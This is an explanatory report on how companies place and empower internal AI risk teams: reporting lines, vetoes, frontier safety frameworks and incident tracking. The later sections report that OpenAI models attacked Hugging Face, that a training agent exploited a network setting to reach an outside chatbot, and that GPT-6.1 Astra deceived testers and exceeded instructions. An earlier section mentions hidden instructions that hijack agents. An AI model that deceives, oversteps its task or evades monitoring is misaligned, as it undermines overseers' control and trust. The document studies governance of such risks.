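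One such case was Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The reviewers helped the product team identify the risk that a draft might not match the radiologist's findings. To meet the review's requirements, the product team left the tool off by default and made radiologists review and approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record. Microsoft first gave the tool to just over 100 radiologists, who used it for 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged. That suggests the drafts were useful, but it does not measure their accuracy, because a busy radiologist may accept a draft with a mistake.

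Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send email and schedule meetings, needed a review because it acts on a user's behalf. The Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified the main risks, including hidden instructions in outside content that could take control of the agent. The product team ran its own tests for these risks and required users to approve any action that sends or changes content, unless they had given permission in their original instructions. The agent also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance, a limit that Halvern might copy for its note-taking tool.

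Microsoft reports that its Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, or about nine a week. That is nearly a quarter of the roughly 1,900 cases it has processed since 2019. More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or similar systems, and nearly 30% involved products built for particular customers. These figures do not include how many proposals the team rejected or substantially changed.

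Sometimes a product team cannot meet a requirement, or a risk remains after the team has added every reasonable safeguard. The company can then block the launch, if someone has the power to do so, or accept the risk and record an exception. Microsoft's rules for deploying other companies' applications require teams to document the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead.

At Halvern, the note-taking team might ask for a three-month exemption from a rule that users must be able to correct any record about themselves. The team would give its reason, a temporary safeguard and a date for meeting the rule. The entry should also name a risk owner, the person who answers for keeping the risk within agreed limits. The central team would check that the safeguard exists and follow up after three months so that the exemption doesn't become permanent unnoticed.

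It would also look at the exceptions together. If seven of Halvern's twelve products have an exception to the same rule, the rule may be impractical, or the company may have accepted much more risk than the people who approved the individual exceptions realised.

### Tracking incidents

After release, most information about failures comes from people close to the product. Microsoft requires product teams to collect user feedback and to have a repeatable process for dealing with problems. Employees and outside researchers can also report problems. In 2025 the company's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Written response plans cover 13 topics so that product, security and legal staff follow the same procedure.

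When Microsoft confirms a problem in one AI service, it opens companion cases for other services that use similar models. Under this procedure, Halvern's homework tutor team would have reported the drug-dose conversations it found, and the central team would have opened cases for the other eleven products. Each product team would then have tested its own product and reported whether its filters caught the fault. Microsoft has also found that attackers exploit differences between products' safety systems, which is another reason to compare them.

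Central records can help when a product's own records fail. Outside researchers found that someone could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the usual audit log. A separate logging platform had recorded the activity, so Microsoft could analyse more than 90 million security logs. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw or harmed a customer.

What a company counts as an incident affects what it learns. Microsoft reported that every AI incident in 2024 involved deliberate misuse and none arose from a malfunction or ordinary use. This may reflect how its products fail, or it may reflect a threshold that attacks meet more easily than slow or scattered harms do. If a user gradually comes to depend on a chatbot, for example, there might never be a single event serious enough to count. Halvern's central team should therefore also track complaints and near misses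 that fall below the threshold.

### The combined report

The central team compiles all this information for executives and the board. Microsoft's Responsible AI Council reviews progress every quarter, and the programme's leaders regularly meet the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Since September 2024, an internal dashboard has also tracked how many teams use the company's central workflow tool and complete the requirements. These figures show when required work is being neglected, but a team can meet every requirement and still release a dangerous product.

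A useful report for Halvern's board would state how many systems are in each risk tier, how long the oldest proposal has waited, how many exceptions are overdue, and how often spot checks find a sorting error. Product teams would supply the figures for their own systems, using common definitions. The central team would combine entries with a common cause. If three products each report a moderate problem and all are waiting for the same fix to the shared model, the board should see one serious problem and the name of the person responsible for fixing it.

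## Where do these teams sit, and to whom do they report?

A team's reporting line is the chain of managers it answers to, who set its budget and pay. Suppose two weeks before Halvern releases a new version of its shared model, the central AI risk team finds that the model still gives dangerous drug doses. If the team belongs to the research division, its head has to take the finding to the executive who promised the release. If it belongs to the legal department, the general counsel can take the finding straight to the chief executive, but the team may have heard about the new version too late to test it properly.

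The table compares the main places where a company can put such a team.

| Placement | Independence from builders | Access to builders | Technical skill | Budget | Closeness to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, compliance or public policy | High, but exposed to the company's legal and political interests | Low unless a rule guarantees it | Strong on law, weak on testing | Steady, but other departments control the computing power | Near the chief executive, far from design choices |
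| Research laboratory | Low | High | High | Good access to computing power, but competes with research projects | Near decisions about models, far from products |
| Engineering or security | Low to moderate | High | High, especially on attacks | Often good, as part of running the products | Near releases and incidents |
| Enterprise risk, under a chief risk officer | High | Moderate to low | Strong on risk methods, weak on AI | Steady | Near the board |
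| Chief AI officer in charge of both adoption and risk | Low | High | Varies | Shared with adoption projects | Very near |

These are tendencies, which follow from what each department is for, and a capable executive can overcome most of them.

A legal or compliance department is used to telling product managers that they can't do something, and it hears early about new laws. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, divides the second line's work among several teams and makes the chief compliance officer or chief legal officer responsible for the legal part. But a lawyer preparing to defend the company in court may not want known faults written down, and few lawyers could tell whether the symptom checker's test scores are believable. A public policy department also has a conflict of interest, because it argues with governments about how strictly to regulate the company.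 If Halvern's central team belonged to that department and found that the shared model could help someone make a poison, its colleagues might be telling legislators in the same week that existing safeguards were enough.

A team in the research laboratory works beside the people who train the model. At Halvern, it would know about the research division's unreleased system and could test a new version while researchers could still change it. But the head of research would set the team's pay and would also want the model released. Laboratory staff may also know little about the products, including which banks have put the customer-service bot on their websites. OpenAI has taken this approach by merging safety work into its research organisation.

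Information security has primary responsibility for AI oversight more often than dedicated AI governance roles do, perhaps partly because security departments already employ engineers who attack the company's own systems and staff who answer alerts at night. But security engineers are trained to look for attackers. Halvern's program for ranking job applicants could treat women unfairly for years without anyone attacking it, and the unfairness would not trigger an alert.

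A chief risk officer already collects reports on fraud, outages and lawsuits and usually presents them to the board, so an AI risk team in that office has an existing route to the directors. The team's pay also doesn't depend on any one product. Banks commonly use this arrangement, but they have decades of records of bad loans, while Halvern knows little about what happens to a child who relies on a homework tutor for three years. Risk staff who usually deal with financial losses may give any harm to that child a low score because they can't put a price on it.

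### One officer for adoption and risk

A chief AI officer is often responsible for both spreading the use of AI and keeping it safe. In April 2025, for example, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which directs each US federal agency to name a chief AI officer who promotes innovation and adoption and also manages risk. Agencies must apply a minimum set of safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious consequences for people's rights or safety. The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system, in writing, if applying it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work.

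The same official therefore gains from adoption and decides when a safeguard obstructs it enough to be waived. OMB limits this conflict by requiring agencies to report waivers to it and requiring the larger agencies to have an AI governance board under the agency's deputy head. The combined role also has advantages, because an officer who helps a department choose and buy a system learns about it months before a separate risk team would, and can't blame another office if the system later fails.

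Halvern could copy this arrangement for the office unit's note-taking tool, where mistakes usually do limited harm and early advice would prevent many of them. It would be a poor way to decide whether a new shared model is safe enough, because a chief AI officer whose bonus depends on adoption would be judging the company's largest adoption project.

### How high the reporting line should go

Whichever department the team belongs to, its findings have to reach someone who can overrule the people building the product. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends whom each part of the three lines model should report to. The first line, which builds and runs AI systems, reports to the chief executive. The second line, which at Halvern includes the central AI risk team, reports to the board of directors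 or its risk committee. The third line, internal audit, reports to the board or its audit committee. The profile is voluntary guidance, mainly for developers of large AI models, and builds on the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Under this proposal, Halvern's chief executive could disagree with the central team but couldn't keep its findings from the directors. In many companies the team would instead report to a general counsel or chief risk officer, who reports to the chief executive. Each manager in that chain could soften a finding, and top management can end up as poorly informed as it was at UBS.

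*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues for involving the board, because only the directors oversee senior management's decisions and they are specifically responsible for considering the longer term. Without them, senior managers may concentrate on short-term performance and ignore risks. The paper also favours having internal audit report separately to the audit committee, which avoids conflicts of interest with the business, but warns that auditors may lack technical expertise.

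But a board that meets a few times a year can't manage fifteen people day to day, so Halvern would have to divide the reporting line. The board's risk committee could appoint the head of the central team, approve its budget and meet the head without other executives present, while the chief risk officer dealt with daily business. The chief executive then couldn't cut the team's funding in response to an unwelcome finding. One drawback is that researchers might speak less freely to the team if they thought every remark would reach the directors.

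A reporting line to the board helps only if the directors understand the reports and are willing to act on them. Founders who control a majority of the votes can usually replace directors who oppose them. Some companies therefore give part of the oversight to a separate body, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example.

Some bodies with "board" in their name do not include directors. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, has a Frontier AI Governance Board whose members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. This combines several of the placements in the table, so a lawyer and a technology risk specialist can question the same test result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42 half marks for having people who can advise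 and challenge management, on the assumption that the governance board does so. It also gave half marks for G42's reporting system, in which the company prepares detailed evaluation results for its most advanced models at least every six months and shares them with the governance board and the executive leadership committee. Because all four members of the governance board work for the company's management, they are in a weak position to challenge the chief executive, though they can challenge a product manager.

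### Google's teams from 2021 to early 2026

Google has tried several of these placements and has published its reasons for most of the moves. At first its AI ethics researchers worked in the research division. Timnit Gebru, who co-led them, left in December 2020 after a dispute with managers over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said she was fired, while Google said she resigned. Google managers reviewed the team's papers, and the company was building the kind of model that this paper criticised.

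Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* that Google then brought its responsible AI teams together under one executive, Marian Croak, to stabilise them. Google also changed its research review process to make it more consistent and transparent, according to its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). In May 2021 Croak announced that the ethics research department would double to 200 people and receive more money over the coming years, but she gave no timetable or amount. A year later, some former members told Tech Brew that they had seen little progress (*One year after promising to double AI ethics team*, 2022). Former staff may not know the whole budget, but their accounts suggest that a research team can't rely much on a promise of funding that has no date.

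A different team, Responsible Innovation, ran central reviews of research and products under Google's AI Principles, the ethical charter the company adopted in 2018. In 2022 Google expanded this team and moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, part of the global affairs division. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) gave the reason as "more centralized governance across all Google product areas". The cloud, devices and health businesses still had customised ethics reviews.

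The reviewers updated their risk assessment method with practices from the compliance office and from enterprise risk management, and aligned it with forthcoming US and EU rules. They conducted hundreds of reviews that year. By then LaMDA, a conversational language model, had gone through eleven reviews.

That same year, reviewers found that Google's image generators could produce deepfakes, and Google at first blocked pictures of people even in internal tests. Researchers later generated 20,000 artificial faces to test whether existing software could recognise photorealistic ones. It could, so Google began to allow images of people without photorealistic faces. Such a compromise depends on reviewers having access to an unreleased model and researchers having time to test a safeguard. Much of this work probably took place before the team moved, so it doesn't show that reviewers in a compliance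 department would get the same access.

Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reported more than 500 reviews in a year, over twice as many as before. Google was also bringing AI reviews into its enterprise risk management, whose tools and records supported the first line's own checks. The move to compliance evidently did not stop the reviewers from handling more work. But generative AI was spreading through Google's products that year, which would have increased the number of reviews wherever the team sat. The number is also weak evidence of how much the reviewers could see or change.

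Early in 2024 Google split up its Responsible Innovation team, according to the magazine WIRED. That April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff about a wider rearrangement in a memo titled *Building for our AI future*. The responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google was also putting all its work on building large models into DeepMind, so the responsible AI researchers were following the people whose work they studied. Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety, where Google was investing more in testing AI. Pichai expected the changes to make responsibilities clearer and improve the exchange of information between models, products and users.

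This left one centre of expertise near the models and another near the products. In February 2026, Laurie Richardson, vice president for Trust and Safety, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility at DeepMind, jointly presented the company's work in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). Google also has a council on artificial general intelligence, made up of senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, which makes recommendations to the board and management on long-term risks and opportunities. The council gives some directors a regular view of the subject, but the people who test each new model do not report to it.

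### The order to leave DeepMind

On 5 August 2026, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis, who had led DeepMind, would become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of the laboratory and reports to Pichai. He oversees Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app. Pichai told staff that Google had to accelerate its AI work. The announcement did not mention the AI responsibility team.

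Later that month Google ordered the team of about 90 people to move from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The Wall Street Journal reported the move after seeing an internal email and message board discussions. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which names the Journal's reporter as Erin Woo, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* both summarise that article, so they don't independently confirm it. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes the move as part of a wider reorganisation in early September.

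The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Some members feared that the move out of DeepMind would compromise the independence of their research and make threats harder to detect. They expected to see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, which could keep them from asking the right research questions. Several therefore asked to transfer to research teams that would stay in DeepMind, but Google refused.

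Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes. In a statement that Blueprint for Free Speech quotes from the Journal, the company said that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would help them better inform safety for both models and products.

This argument has some merit, because researchers who study psychological effects might learn a lot from colleagues who read complaints about Google's products, and two separate teams can easily study the same problem without knowing it. But in 2024 Google had moved responsible AI staff into DeepMind to be close to the models, while in 2026 it gave priority to bringing responsibility teams closer to one another. Both reasons are sensible, but a company can't put a team next to everyone it needs to talk to. Google's choice therefore depends on whether it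 thinks the most serious problems are missed because its responsibility teams are too far from one another or because they are too far from the developers.

### Independence from whom?

The move takes the staff out of the chain of command that builds Gemini. In DeepMind, the executive above them was responsible for developing the model and for the app that runs on it. Under the three lines model, leaving that chain should make them more independent, so their complaint about independence may seem strange.

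But a team can be independent of the builders without being independent of the company's political interests. If the responsibility team finds that a model gives real help with a chemical weapon, the builders have a reason to play the finding down because it could delay a release. The company's lobbyists have a different reason, because a legislator could cite the finding in support of a stricter law. They could play it down without altering any test result, by delaying publication or giving more money to studies of subjects on which Google already looks good. The reports about the August order contain no evidence that global affairs has done this, but the staff still saw the conflict of interest.

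The move could also help, because global affairs deals with governments and its leaders may take a finding about biological weapons more seriously than a product manager would. Its lawyers and policy staff also know what regulators will ask for. The benefit would depend on whether global affairs uses the team's findings to argue inside Google for a safer model, or mainly to reassure people outside the company.

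Where a team sits also affects its access to information. A team outside the laboratory can still run a fixed set of questions on each new model, but it is less likely to hear that developers have given the model a longer memory or changed how it answers distressed users. Its tests could then keep producing good results while missing the new risk. This is probably what the staff meant by asking the right research questions. Access matters especially for their work on chatbots and psychology, where the important risk may come from a feature that nobody outside the development team has seen yet.

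Safety research teams stayed in DeepMind after the move, and as of February 2026 the laboratory's own launch forum approved model releases. The move may matter little if the responsibility team keeps a place in that process and can see models during training, but it could matter a lot if the team has to request each model version from developers under pressure to release it.

The staff voiced their fears before the move, so these are predictions by well-informed people with a stake in the outcome. A later failure would not prove them right, because Google changed the head of DeepMind in the same month and was preparing new models. Better evidence would come from the company's internal records: how many days before a release the team receives a model, how often developers turn down its requests, how many of its specialists leave, and how long the team waits for permission to publish its findings.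 Comparing these figures before and after September would test the specific harms the staff predicted, though it would not settle the matter.

How long before release the central team receives a model affects whether researchers can fix faults in time. Suppose Halvern's central team needs ten working days to test a new version of the shared model, and researchers need another fifteen to fix a serious fault and test it again. If the team receives the model thirty working days before release, they can finish all this with five days to spare. If it receives the model twelve working days before release, the test results arrive with two days left. Halvern must then either delay the release by thirteen working days or release a model with a known fault, and only a senior executive can settle the dispute over which to do.

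A team with poor access needs more independence, because it will more often have to ask for a delay. Halvern could reduce the problem by putting the central team under the chief risk officer and giving it written rights of access in the research division. The division would have to provide every new version thirty working days before release, along with a version without safeguards and enough computing power to test both. The team would record each request that the division refused or met late, and send the list to the board's risk committee every quarter. The directors could then see whether researchers had begun to restrict the team's access, even in a year when no product had failed.

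## What power does it have to delay or stop a launch?

A central AI risk team's power over a launch depends on its decision rights, the formal powers to approve, delay or stop something. Suppose Halvern's consumer unit wants to release a homework tutor that remembers each child from one school year to the next. The central team thinks children may come to depend on it and asks for three more weeks of work. The head of the consumer unit wants to launch before term starts and expects each week of delay to cost $2 million. The outcome depends largely on Halvern's rules for resolving such disagreements.

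### From advice to a veto

If the central team can only advise, the tutor launches on schedule unless the product head decides otherwise. The team has to persuade the product head, and its best argument may be that a delay serves the product head's own interests, for instance by avoiding a scandal in the first month of term. A respected team with good evidence can achieve a lot this way, but it cannot stop the launch if the product head has heard the evidence and still wants to go ahead.

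Mandatory consultation obliges the product head to show the risk team the product and wait for a written opinion before launching. The product head may ignore the opinion, but doing so becomes riskier because everyone could read the warning after an accident. The risk team could also delay a launch by answering slowly, so the rule needs a deadline for the opinion.

Sign-off means that the tutor cannot launch until the risk team confirms that the tutor meets a list of conditions. If the team doesn't respond, the launch is now blocked, whereas before it would have gone ahead. Much of the bargaining shifts to what goes on the list. If the list covers wrong answers and private data but not dependence, the team has to sign despite its worry about dependence, and the product head has a reason to keep dependence off the list. Signing also makes the team partly responsible for what follows, so it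 may ask for more paperwork than the risk warrants.

A veto lets the team refuse a launch on its own judgement, even when the product meets every listed condition. In many companies executives could override the veto. Suppose an appeal to Halvern's chief executive takes a week, and the engineers don't work on the problem in the meantime. Accepting the three weeks of work costs the product head $6 million. An appeal costs $2 million for the lost week, plus another $6 million if it fails. If the probability of winning is p, the expected cost of appealing in millions of dollars is 2 + 6(1 − p), which is less than the cost of accepting the work whenever p is above one third.

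If the chief executive sides with product heads half the time, an appeal costs $5 million on average, and the product head would accept up to two and a half weeks of extra work to avoid one. If the chief executive sides with them 90% of the time, the average cost falls to $2.6 million, and the product head would accept little more than a week, even though the written rule is the same. The central team knows these odds, and each appeal it loses encourages the next product head to appeal, so it may save its veto for the worst cases. A year without vetoes could therefore mean that product heads fix problems early or that the team has given up on using its veto.

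When only the board can override the veto, the chief executive's sympathy no longer helps the product head. If the board's risk committee next meets in four weeks, waiting for it costs $8 million. That is more than the work would cost, so the product head would give in even if certain to win the appeal. Giving in protects the children if the team is right, but if the team is wrong, Halvern loses $6 million because nobody could correct the mistake in time. A committee that can meet at short notice would reduce this problem.

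These sums leave out the harm to children, which a good product head would also consider. They also leave out how the power to cancel a launch might affect candour. An engineer might casually mention a doubt to a colleague who can only advise, but not to one with that power.

### Who recommends and who decides

AI developers describe some of these decision rights in their frontier safety frameworks. The table shows the arrangements at five companies. The entry for OpenAI is based on its own text. The other four are based on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a comparison of twelve companies' published frameworks by researchers at SaferAI, a group that assesses AI developers' risk management.

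| Company and version | Who recommends | Who decides | Who stands above the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Staff, through reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the reports |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | The Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the decision |
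| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Not named | An "appropriate governance function" | Not named |
| Microsoft, framework as scored in 2025 | Not clearly set out | Designated senior executives | The company's general governance, including internal audit |
| Meta, framework as scored in 2025 | Staff from several disciplines, with outside experts where relevant | A leadership team | Not clearly set out |

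OpenAI gives the most detail about how a recommendation becomes a decision. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI staff, reads a report on what the model can do and decides whether the model has reached a capability threshold or needs deeper testing. The group then assesses a second report, on safeguards, and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. It is supposed to keep its requests as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. OpenAI's leadership receives all the group's recommendations and makes the final decision, and can also decide without the group's participation.

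The group therefore sits near the bottom of the scale from advice to veto, at advice or mandatory consultation. Its one firm decision right is to settle unclear cases about whether the framework covers a model. A request for deeper testing can also delay a launch in practice, if leadership is willing to wait for the results.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by the leadership. This is weaker protection than a veto that only the board can lift, because the launch goes ahead unless the directors act, so they need to hear about a dispute in time. The committee has some independence from management. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was no longer a member and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, would chair it. The framework does not name the members of the Safety Advisory Group, according to *Top OpenAI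 catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, so outsiders cannot check how many of them also build models.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, appears to set a firmer rule, mainly to meet legal duties in California and the EU. If the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures bring the risk down. The rule's strictness still depends on the people who apply it, because someone has to judge which level is acceptable. The Safety Advisory Group informs the written justification.

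Anthropic gives a named person more formal authority. Its Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant decisions to train or deploy a model and making sure that safety work has enough resources. The officer and the chief executive together make the "ultimate determination". The officer has a veto if both must agree, but is closer to a senior adviser if the chief executive prevails in a disagreement. The SaferAI researchers could not tell whether the officer belongs to the first line, which makes the decisions, or the second, which challenges them. Staff can report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and reports about the officer's conduct can go to directors.

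Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Trust & Compliance Council as its review bodies. Version 3.0 replaced all three names with the phrase in the table, so readers cannot tell whether the Responsibility and Safety Council still advises on a given model or has any power to stop it. Google's February 2026 progress report supplies some of the missing information by naming DeepMind's launch forum, but Google has reorganised its responsibility teams since then.

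Microsoft's framework makes designated senior executives the risk owners. It also mentions a Chief Responsible AI Officer but does not clearly define what that person may decide. Meta commits to stop developing a model if safeguards fail, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes it describes. A product head at Meta could therefore argue against stopping on the grounds that a rival's model already makes the same attack possible.

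Other companies' policies allow a similar argument. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's also allow comparisons with competitors. The reasoning is defensible, because one company's restraint achieves less when customers can get the same capability elsewhere. But these provisions weaken a risk team's position in a dispute about a launch, because the product head can cite a competitor's behaviour as well as evidence about the model.

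Companies keep changing these rules. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3 of its policy with a long public explanation. The new version removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. Google DeepMind changed its framework without a comparable explanation. xAI, which develops the Grok models, replaced "would" with "may" throughout much of its framework between February and August 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If a company can rewrite its framework shortly before a difficult launch, its risk team has less power than the current text suggests.

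### Scores for the written rules

The SaferAI researchers scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Scores ranged from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary description. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas, one of which is risk governance, which covers who decides, who advises and challenges, who audits, and what the board oversees. One researcher scored that area first, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

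The median score for risk governance was 20%. A company that adopted the best practice any of the twelve companies had written down for each criterion would score 75%, which suggests that most companies could describe much stronger governance without inventing new practices. But no company operates this combination, which would include Anthropic's officer, OpenAI's advisory group and G42's governance board, so nobody knows how well the parts would work together.

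| | Risk governance overall | Executive risk officer | Challenge to management | Board-level oversight | Internal audit | Central risk function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 50% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 50% | 0% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 25% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% | 0% |
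| Best practice among all twelve | 75% | 75% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The twelve companies had written more about how they would decide whether to go ahead with a model than about who could resist that decision. Ten of them scored at least 50% on their decision procedures, including Meta and Microsoft at 75%. But the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit.

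The last column is the most relevant here, because it measures whether a framework describes a central function that coordinates all AI risk management. NVIDIA scored highest because its framework describes risk teams with "the authority and expertise to intervene", although it does not specify their exact roles. Naver, the South Korean internet company, received 25% for a working group, and Magic, which develops coding models, received 10% for a team that runs evaluations. The other nine scored 0%.

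A company that scored zero may still have such a function, because the researchers read only the frameworks. Microsoft scored 0% despite its Office of Responsible AI, whose work may appear in other documents. A high score can also overstate what a company does in practice. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a public summary of a model's tests and limits, after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came second in risk governance with 38%. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can judge the scores for themselves.

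The scores predate Anthropic's version 3 and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. They are best read as a record of what companies had publicly promised by 2025, and are a poor guide to who would win an argument inside a company.

### Stopping work before a launch

A power that applies only to launches comes too late for risks from internal deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses some of these risks. It applies to significant AI agents that only employees use, and it requires safeguards during development for models that reach its highest threshold, "Critical".

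OpenAI added earlier checks after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest model it planned to release, and held back its largest planned training run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run on a frontier model.

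OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The board's committee oversees the decisions at each stage. The Safety Advisory Group "may" check them, so its involvement appears to be optional at some stages. OpenAI can also stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard.

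Stopping a model also takes equipment and staff. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause. It has also set up a system called Control Room, which cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The system works through the shared computing infrastructure, so researchers do not have to write a stop function into their own programs. A switch like this gives a risk team real power only if someone on duty may use it without first convincing the people running the experiment.

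### Bing in India and GPT-6.1 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft tested an early version of the model in its Bing search engine in India. According to press reports in 2024, the test bypassed a safety board that the two companies ran jointly.

In the later case, OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond what testers asked without checking back for further directions.

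GPT-6.1 Astra was stopped because of its behaviour in alignment tests. How dangerous the models were cannot fully explain the difference, because OpenAI had released the earlier GPT-6 Astra that same month even though it was the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that with the right tools such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reaching the threshold led to stronger safeguards but did not stop the launch.

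The outcomes probably differed partly because the people with authority over GPT-6.1 Astra saw the test results before the release. If the reports about India are right, the joint board did not get that chance. A board cannot veto a trial that nobody submits for review, even if only directors can override its veto. The people running a small trial in one country may not have thought of it as a launch. Halvern could avoid this ambiguity by requiring a review before anyone outside the development team uses a new model, even in a small trial.

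Control over the product may also have mattered. OpenAI trained, tested and planned to sell GPT-6.1 Astra itself, so its leadership could cancel the release with a single decision. The joint board, by contrast, oversaw a search engine that belonged to one of the two partners. Large groups have a similar problem when a subsidiary can switch on a feature using its own engineers and servers, whatever the head office has decided.

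The cancellation was probably easier to accept than some others would be. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. But OpenAI had launched three other models that September and could keep selling them. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so sales and safety staff shared some reasons to hold it back. A model that works well for customers but gives a few of them dangerous help with biology would be a harder test of a risk team's power.

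The cancellation did not hold up the product line for long. On 26 October, OpenAI published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next Astra model and includes a section on deception, followed on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. A seven-week delay is still a substantial setback in a market where companies release models every month, but it is much smaller than losing a whole generation of models.

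The public accounts of the cancellation leave out the most important fact, which is whether anyone senior wanted to release the model. If the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release and OpenAI's leadership agreed at once, the case shows that the leadership took the tests seriously. It does not show that the group could have stopped a launch the leadership wanted, because a team that could only give advice could have produced the same result.

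### How much outsiders can tell

Outsiders see a biased sample of disputes over launches. Suppose Halvern's central team objects to ten launches in a year and loses nine of the arguments. The nine launches would look ordinary to the public, while newspapers would write about the one cancellation. Someone who judged the team by the press coverage would think it powerful. A team that persuades product heads to fix problems months earlier might never cause a cancellation for the press to report.

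The two cases also became public in different ways, and outsiders cannot rely on either. The reports about Bing came more than a year after GPT-4's release. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra only after the Wall Street Journal reported it earlier the same day. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to publish test results and the reasons for its decision when it makes a major deployment, but this does not oblige it to explain why it never deployed a model. Employees can ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits for sensitive information, so they may know more than the public about whether the leadership followed it.

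Outside assessors with access to internal records could partly close this gap. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that will evaluate its models and safeguards from within. The protocols cover conversations with employees, dispute resolution and publication of findings. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

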